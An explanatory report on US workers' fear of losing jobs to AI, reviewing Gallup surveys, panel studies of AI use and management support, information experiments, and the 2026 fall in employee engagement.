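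*Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017) reports that workers in the Health and Retirement Study put their chance of losing their job within a year at about 16% on average, but only about 3% lost it. Their answers still helped predict who would lose their job, even after accounting for occupation, pay and employment history, presumably because people notice things such as a shrinking order book or a hostile boss.

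Part of the overestimate may come from people answering "50%" when they mean they don't know. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks Americans of all working ages a similar question every month, and the average answer has usually been in the low to mid-teens. At October's rate, employers would make about 12 layoffs per 100 jobs in a year. But some people lose several short-term jobs in that time, so the share of workers who lose a job must be lower.

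None of these studies asked workers about technology. Predicting a job loss of any kind is easier than predicting one caused by technology, because a worker can see that the company is in trouble without knowing why. To predict a loss caused by AI, the worker also has to judge what AI will be able to do in a few years and whether the employer will use it to cut staff. A worker may correctly expect to lose a job and be wrong about the cause. Past experience is also a poor guide when the technology is changing this quickly, so workers' forecasts could be too high or too low.

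In Gallup's workforce survey, 18% of employees thought they were likely to lose their job to technology within five years. Unlike a worry, that forecast can be checked for accuracy. If all of them are right, and the rest of the workforce faces no such losses, about 29 million people will lose jobs to technology by early 2031, or 5.7 million a year. That would equal about 30% of all layoffs at October's rate. Employers are currently announcing about 174,000 AI-related job cuts a year. If only half of the 18% are right, annual job losses to technology would still be about 16 times that number.

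## What makes workers worry, and what worry does

Because Gallup interviews a new random sample of workers each August, it can measure well how many worry, but it can't easily find out why. Between August 2025 and August 2026, AI models improved, more employers adopted them, companies blamed them for layoffs, and journalists wrote about all of it. Every US worker lived through these changes, so there is no unaffected group whose level of worry could be compared with the 27%.

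Interviewing the same people twice would show whose worry had grown, but not necessarily why. A bookkeeper who became worried over twelve months might have started using a chatbot, read about layoffs and failed to find a better job in that time. To separate these possible causes, researchers need workers who experienced one without the others, ideally by chance.

### Possible causes of the 2026 rise

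If more capable AI caused the rise, worry should have grown most in jobs whose tasks AI had recently become able to do, even among workers who never use it. Some evidence fits this prediction. Makridis found that workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear losing their job, and that the gap between them and other workers began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier automation mostly threatened routine manual work, so the white-collar workers seem to have current AI in mind.

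The timing fits less well, because AI also improved a great deal between August 2023 and August 2025, when Gallup's figure went from 22% to 20%. Perhaps workers took notice only when AI could finish a whole task instead of helping with part of it, but these surveys didn't test that.

AI use at work is easier to study, because people in the same occupation use it to different degrees. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 US workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026, asking them to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20%. It was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Among users in the same broad occupation and demographic group, estimates were 3.2 percentage points higher for every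 ten extra hours of use a week.

Fear also varied with the type of use. About 49% of the less fearful users used AI to help with writing, compared with 34% of the more fearful ones. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics or designing technology. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn how replaceable they are by watching AI do a central part of their job. But fearful workers may also practice more with AI to keep up, and a comparison between users can't rule that out.

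Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, reached a similar conclusion from a Pew survey of about 5,100 workers. Among heavy AI users, those who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general were about 51 percentage points more likely to expect a major impact on themselves. Among light users, the difference was about 41 points. This is weaker evidence about fear, because a "major impact" can be welcome. The survey also took place in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. About 35% of the workers already counted as heavy AI users, so many of them were probably thinking of things like voice assistants.

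Even if using AI causes fear, AI use would have had to spread implausibly fast to explain the whole rise. If another 10% of workers became frequent users within a year, and this made each of them 12.9 percentage points more likely to expect to lose their job (the largest of Makridis's estimates), the share of all workers expecting job loss would rise by 1.3 points. That share rose by three points in Gallup's workforce survey, and worry rose by seven points in the August poll. Hartley and colleagues also found that the share of workers using AI levelled off in late 2025, shortly before fear increased.

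Employers' announcements are likely to worry people most in the companies and industries they come from, and soon after they are made. Gallup found that in early 2026, about a third of employees in finance (32%), insurance (32%) and technology (31%) thought they were likely to lose their job to technology within five years. These industries have had prominent layoffs, but they also use AI heavily, and either could explain the figures. A better test would compare workers who happened to be interviewed just before a large announcement with those interviewed just after it.

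Announcements of AI-related job cuts may have contributed to workers' fear, but the timing only partly fits. According to The State of AI, AI was the most common reason employers gave for job cuts in March, April and May 2026. Gallup's February survey had already found more workers expecting to lose their jobs, though employers had announced some AI-related cuts before then. Few workers seem to hear about such plans from their own leaders. HR Dive reported that in a worldwide survey of 8,500 workers, fewer than a quarter had heard from their chief executive about AI's impact on the business.

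That leaves news coverage as the likely way one company's layoffs frighten another company's staff. If coverage caused the rise, worry should have grown even in jobs where AI can do little of the work, and mostly among people who follow the news. Coverage should also affect people's views of the country more than views of their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, pessimism about the country rose 14 points, while concern about people's own jobs rose nine. But more capable AI could produce the same pattern. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on what each worker had read or watched, which none of these polls collected.

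Weak hiring is the least convincing explanation for the 2026 rise, because hiring improved over the year and Saad found that workers' other job worries were largely stable. Still, the job market probably affects how people see AI. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, reports that workers who were pessimistic about the availability of good jobs or dissatisfied with their careers were 18 to 26 points more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs. This may explain why worry was already high before the 2026 rise.

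AI use and exposure explain fairly well who worries, but they explain less well why worry rose in 2026 and not in 2024. Announcements and news coverage are plausible reasons for the rise, but nobody has properly tested them.

### Gallup's study of AI use and management

Gallup's own research on the causes of worry uses its workforce survey. Makridis, a senior researcher at Gallup, analyzed four waves from 2023 to early 2026. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a companion paper on the same panel, gives the sample as more than 30,000 employees.

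Makridis measured fear using the survey's question about job loss within five years. In most waves, workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to answer "very likely" as those who used it a few times a month or a year. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

Makridis found that employees who strongly agreed that their organization cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected, were about six to seven points less likely to fear losing their job. The difference was concentrated among frequent AI users and was small among infrequent ones. In Gallup's article, the additional fear associated with frequent use was 6.8 points lower among workers who felt most respected and 11.1 points lower among those who felt their organization cared about them.

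The academic version, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), estimates that frequent use goes with 3 to 12.9 points more fear, depending heavily on which other factors the statistical model includes. Wellbeing support reduces that by "up to" 9.0 points, compared with 11.1 in Gallup's article. The direction of the result is the same in both.

The 6.8 points apply only to frequent users, but Gallup calls them a large share of the 19% of all workers who think they are likely to lose their job. If a quarter of workers were frequent users and all of them moved to the highest respect rating, the 19% would fall by at most 1.7 points.

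#### Whether the same people were followed

Gallup did follow the same people for part of the study. Comparing different workers can mislead, because a naturally anxious person may both fear AI and dislike the job. A panel allows researchers to compare each worker with the same worker at another time. The usual model is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta F_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where *y* is an outcome such as the engagement of worker *i* in wave *t*, and *F* is 1 if the worker fears job loss in that wave and 0 if not. The term *α* absorbs everything about the worker that stays constant, including personality, and *δ* absorbs changes that affect everyone. The estimate of *β* then depends on workers whose fear changed between waves. Someone who gave the same answer every time adds nothing to it.

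In these comparisons, workers who thought job loss at least somewhat likely differed from themselves at calmer times in four ways:

| Outcome | Difference when the worker feared job loss |
|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Burnout | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Actively looking for another job | 4.1 percentage points more likely |

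A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A fall of 0.20 standard deviations would move a worker from the middle of the engagement ranking to about the 42nd percentile, a small but noticeable drop.

According to Gallup's article, the reduction in fear among well-managed AI users also held when comparing the same worker at different times, and after allowing for trends in each industry and occupation. However, the working paper's abstract describes the six-to-seven-point difference between workers with strong and weak support as cross-sectional, meaning it compares different people.

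#### Whether AI use causes the fear

Gallup's article says that AI use "raises anxiety about job displacement", and its title says that managers reassure workers. The data don't justify either claim. Comparing each worker with themselves over time rules out fixed traits as an explanation, but not things that change at the same time as fear. Suppose a company loses a major client, and its managers push staff to use AI, stop showing much concern for their wellbeing and start planning layoffs. Fear, AI use and burnout would rise together, even if AI use had no effect on fear.

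Burnout could also cause worry about AI, by making workers gloomier about everything. And because each worker rates the employer, the risk and the job in the same survey, a bad week could affect all three answers.

The support questions also cover respect and whether the organization cares, which depend on more than the manager. An employer that treats people well may be less likely to replace them with AI, so its workers would be right to feel safer. To test whether managers reduce fear, Gallup could train a random selection of managers and compare their teams with those of untrained managers.

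Gallup's commercial interest matters more here than in its polls, because it sells courses for managers and advice on AI adoption. The article recommends that companies hold more one-on-one conversations and monitor engagement. Both may be sensible, but a company that sells help with them should have stronger evidence before it uses causal language.

### Whether fear changes what workers do

Studies in other countries agree only partly with Gallup's findings. Yamada (2026) found that anxiety about AI made Japanese workers less engaged and more likely to want to leave. Middle-aged workers were the exception, and seemed more determined to keep their jobs. Yamada tried to test whether anxiety caused these changes by using only the part of it that could be predicted from how exposed a worker's occupation was to automation. This method works only if exposure affects engagement through anxiety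 alone, which is doubtful because AI can also make an exposed job duller or more interesting.

Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, tracked what workers did later by using a Finnish survey of working life that the country's statistics office links to official employment records. Workers who feared that technology would replace them were no more likely than other workers to change occupation, return to education or stop working. Looking for another job, as Gallup's fearful workers did, is a much smaller step than any of these. Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's strong safety net may soften the effects of fear.

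In the Finnish data, fear of replacement was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, while Gallup's US figure rose from 15% to 22% over the same years. But only 9% of Finnish employees personally worked with AI in 2023, and the Finnish survey's move from face-to-face interviews to online forms could have hidden a change.

### Experiments that change what workers know

In an information experiment, researchers give facts about automation to a randomly chosen part of a sample, give the rest nothing or something neutral, and then ask everyone the same questions. The groups are alike on average beforehand, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would explain comes from the information.

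Lergetporer and co-authors (2023) told workers how automatable their occupation was. On average, the workers had underestimated this, especially those in the most automatable jobs. The information made them more concerned about their professional future and more willing to take further training. In highly automatable occupations, willingness to train rose by five percentage points.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found the opposite effect on worry in *The End of Work Feels Near*. When they gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on automation's likely effects on the labor market, concern fell. The two results are compatible because learning that software can do most of a bookkeeper's tasks gives a worker a new reason to worry, while learning that past automation did not cause mass unemployment removes one.

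Arntz and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper in July 2022, before ChatGPT. A majority of their respondents already saw technology as a major threat to employment overall, but only about a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

Golin and Rauh (2022) gave US workers information about the chance of losing jobs like theirs to automation. According to *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a similar experiment with employers, the information increased workers' support for redistribution but had little effect on their plans to retrain. It also made them more likely to say they would join a union. Before the experiment, the workers who feared automation most were also the most likely to plan to retrain, so a survey alone would have suggested that fear leads to retraining. The result may differ from Lergetporer's because the two teams asked about different things, and taking a course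 is easier than preparing for a new occupation.

More recent experiments focus on AI specifically. In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and a colleague had people read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no date. Even the earliest date did little to make people worry about their own jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Menon called beliefs about automation "stubborn". The text covered professions from software engineering to nursing, so readers could easily have decided that it did not apply to them. Lergetporer gave readers information about their own occupations, which had a clearer effect.

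This makes it less likely that general news stories caused the 2026 rise, but it doesn't rule them out. Reading one passage in a survey is very different from reading a year of headlines, especially if some are about the worker's own industry.

Managers reacted much more strongly. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain each watched a short video on one of three subjects: AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or a neutral topic. Those who saw the displacement video became less willing to adopt AI or promote it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move a typical manager from the middle of the group to roughly the bottom third. The experiment measured intentions immediately after the video, and managers may have felt differently once they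 were back at work with a budget to meet. But if the effect lasts, fear of displacement could slow the adoption of AI.

There is less sign that worry has changed politics. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) noted that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, and ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. Their observation is consistent with Gallup's 2023 figures, which showed no party divide.

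### The fall in employee engagement

In October 2026, *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* (Harter, 2026) reported that only 29% of US employees in Gallup's August workforce survey were engaged in their work. Gallup was also asking about job obsolescence in a telephone survey that month. Gallup defines engagement as involvement in and enthusiasm for one's work and workplace. The figure peaked at 36% in 2020, fell to 31% by 2024 and stayed there until the middle of 2026.

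The survey covered 21,648 adults and had a margin of error of one point, according to UA.News' *Employee engagement in the US falls to lowest level since 2011*. If the previous quarter's survey was about as large, the margin for the difference between them is about 1.4 points, so the two-point fall is probably real. Gallup cautioned that one quarter does not establish a trend and that the survey cannot identify AI as the cause. The headline of TechRadar's *US workers are less engaged at their jobs than ever* includes the claim that "many are blaming AI", but the article doesn't show employees doing so.

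Some of Gallup's findings suggest that AI may have contributed to the fall in engagement. Engagement fell by five points among fully remote employees, two among hybrid employees and about one among everyone else. The declines were particularly large among remote and hybrid staff in organizations that had adopted AI. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reported that in the first half of the year, employees in organizations that had adopted AI were six points more engaged than those in other organizations. By the third quarter, the two groups were at similar levels.

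A rough calculation assumes that 47% of employees worked in adopting organizations and that the six-point gap closed completely. On those assumptions, engagement fell from about 34% to 29% in adopting organizations and hardly changed elsewhere. Some of that drop could have come from less engaged workplaces taking up AI and joining the adopters. But reclassifying workplaces can't lower the national figure, so some employees must have become less engaged.

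Even so, organizations that have adopted AI differ from others in other ways. Many are in technology, finance and professional services, where layoffs or stricter office-attendance rules could also have hurt morale, particularly among remote staff. Gallup could learn more by surveying the same employees before and after their employer adopts AI, and comparing them with similar employees whose employers adopt it later.

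Fear of losing one's job to AI is unlikely to be the main reason engagement fell. If engagement scores follow a bell curve, the drop of 0.20 standard deviations that Makridis found would lower a worker's chance of being engaged from 31% to about 24%. If another seven in every 100 workers had become fearful, national engagement would have fallen by only about half a percentage point. The timing doesn't fit either, because much of the increase in fear had happened by March and engagement was still 31% in the second quarter.

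Answers to the survey's other questions suggest that employees were unsure what their employers wanted. The share who strongly agreed that they knew what was expected of them fell from 49% in the first half of the year to 46%, and the share who felt that someone at work cared about them fell from 40% to 37%. AI could have caused this confusion without making anyone fear for their job, for example if a company told staff to use a new tool without explaining what it was for.

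Falling engagement has so far been a poor guide to workers' anxiety about AI, although Makridis advises employers to treat it as a possible early sign. Engagement fell by five points between 2020 and 2024, when most workplaces had not adopted AI, and then held steady while fear of job loss rose. Frequent users of AI are the most afraid that it will take their jobs, yet employees who use it at least weekly are eight points more engaged than colleagues who use it less.
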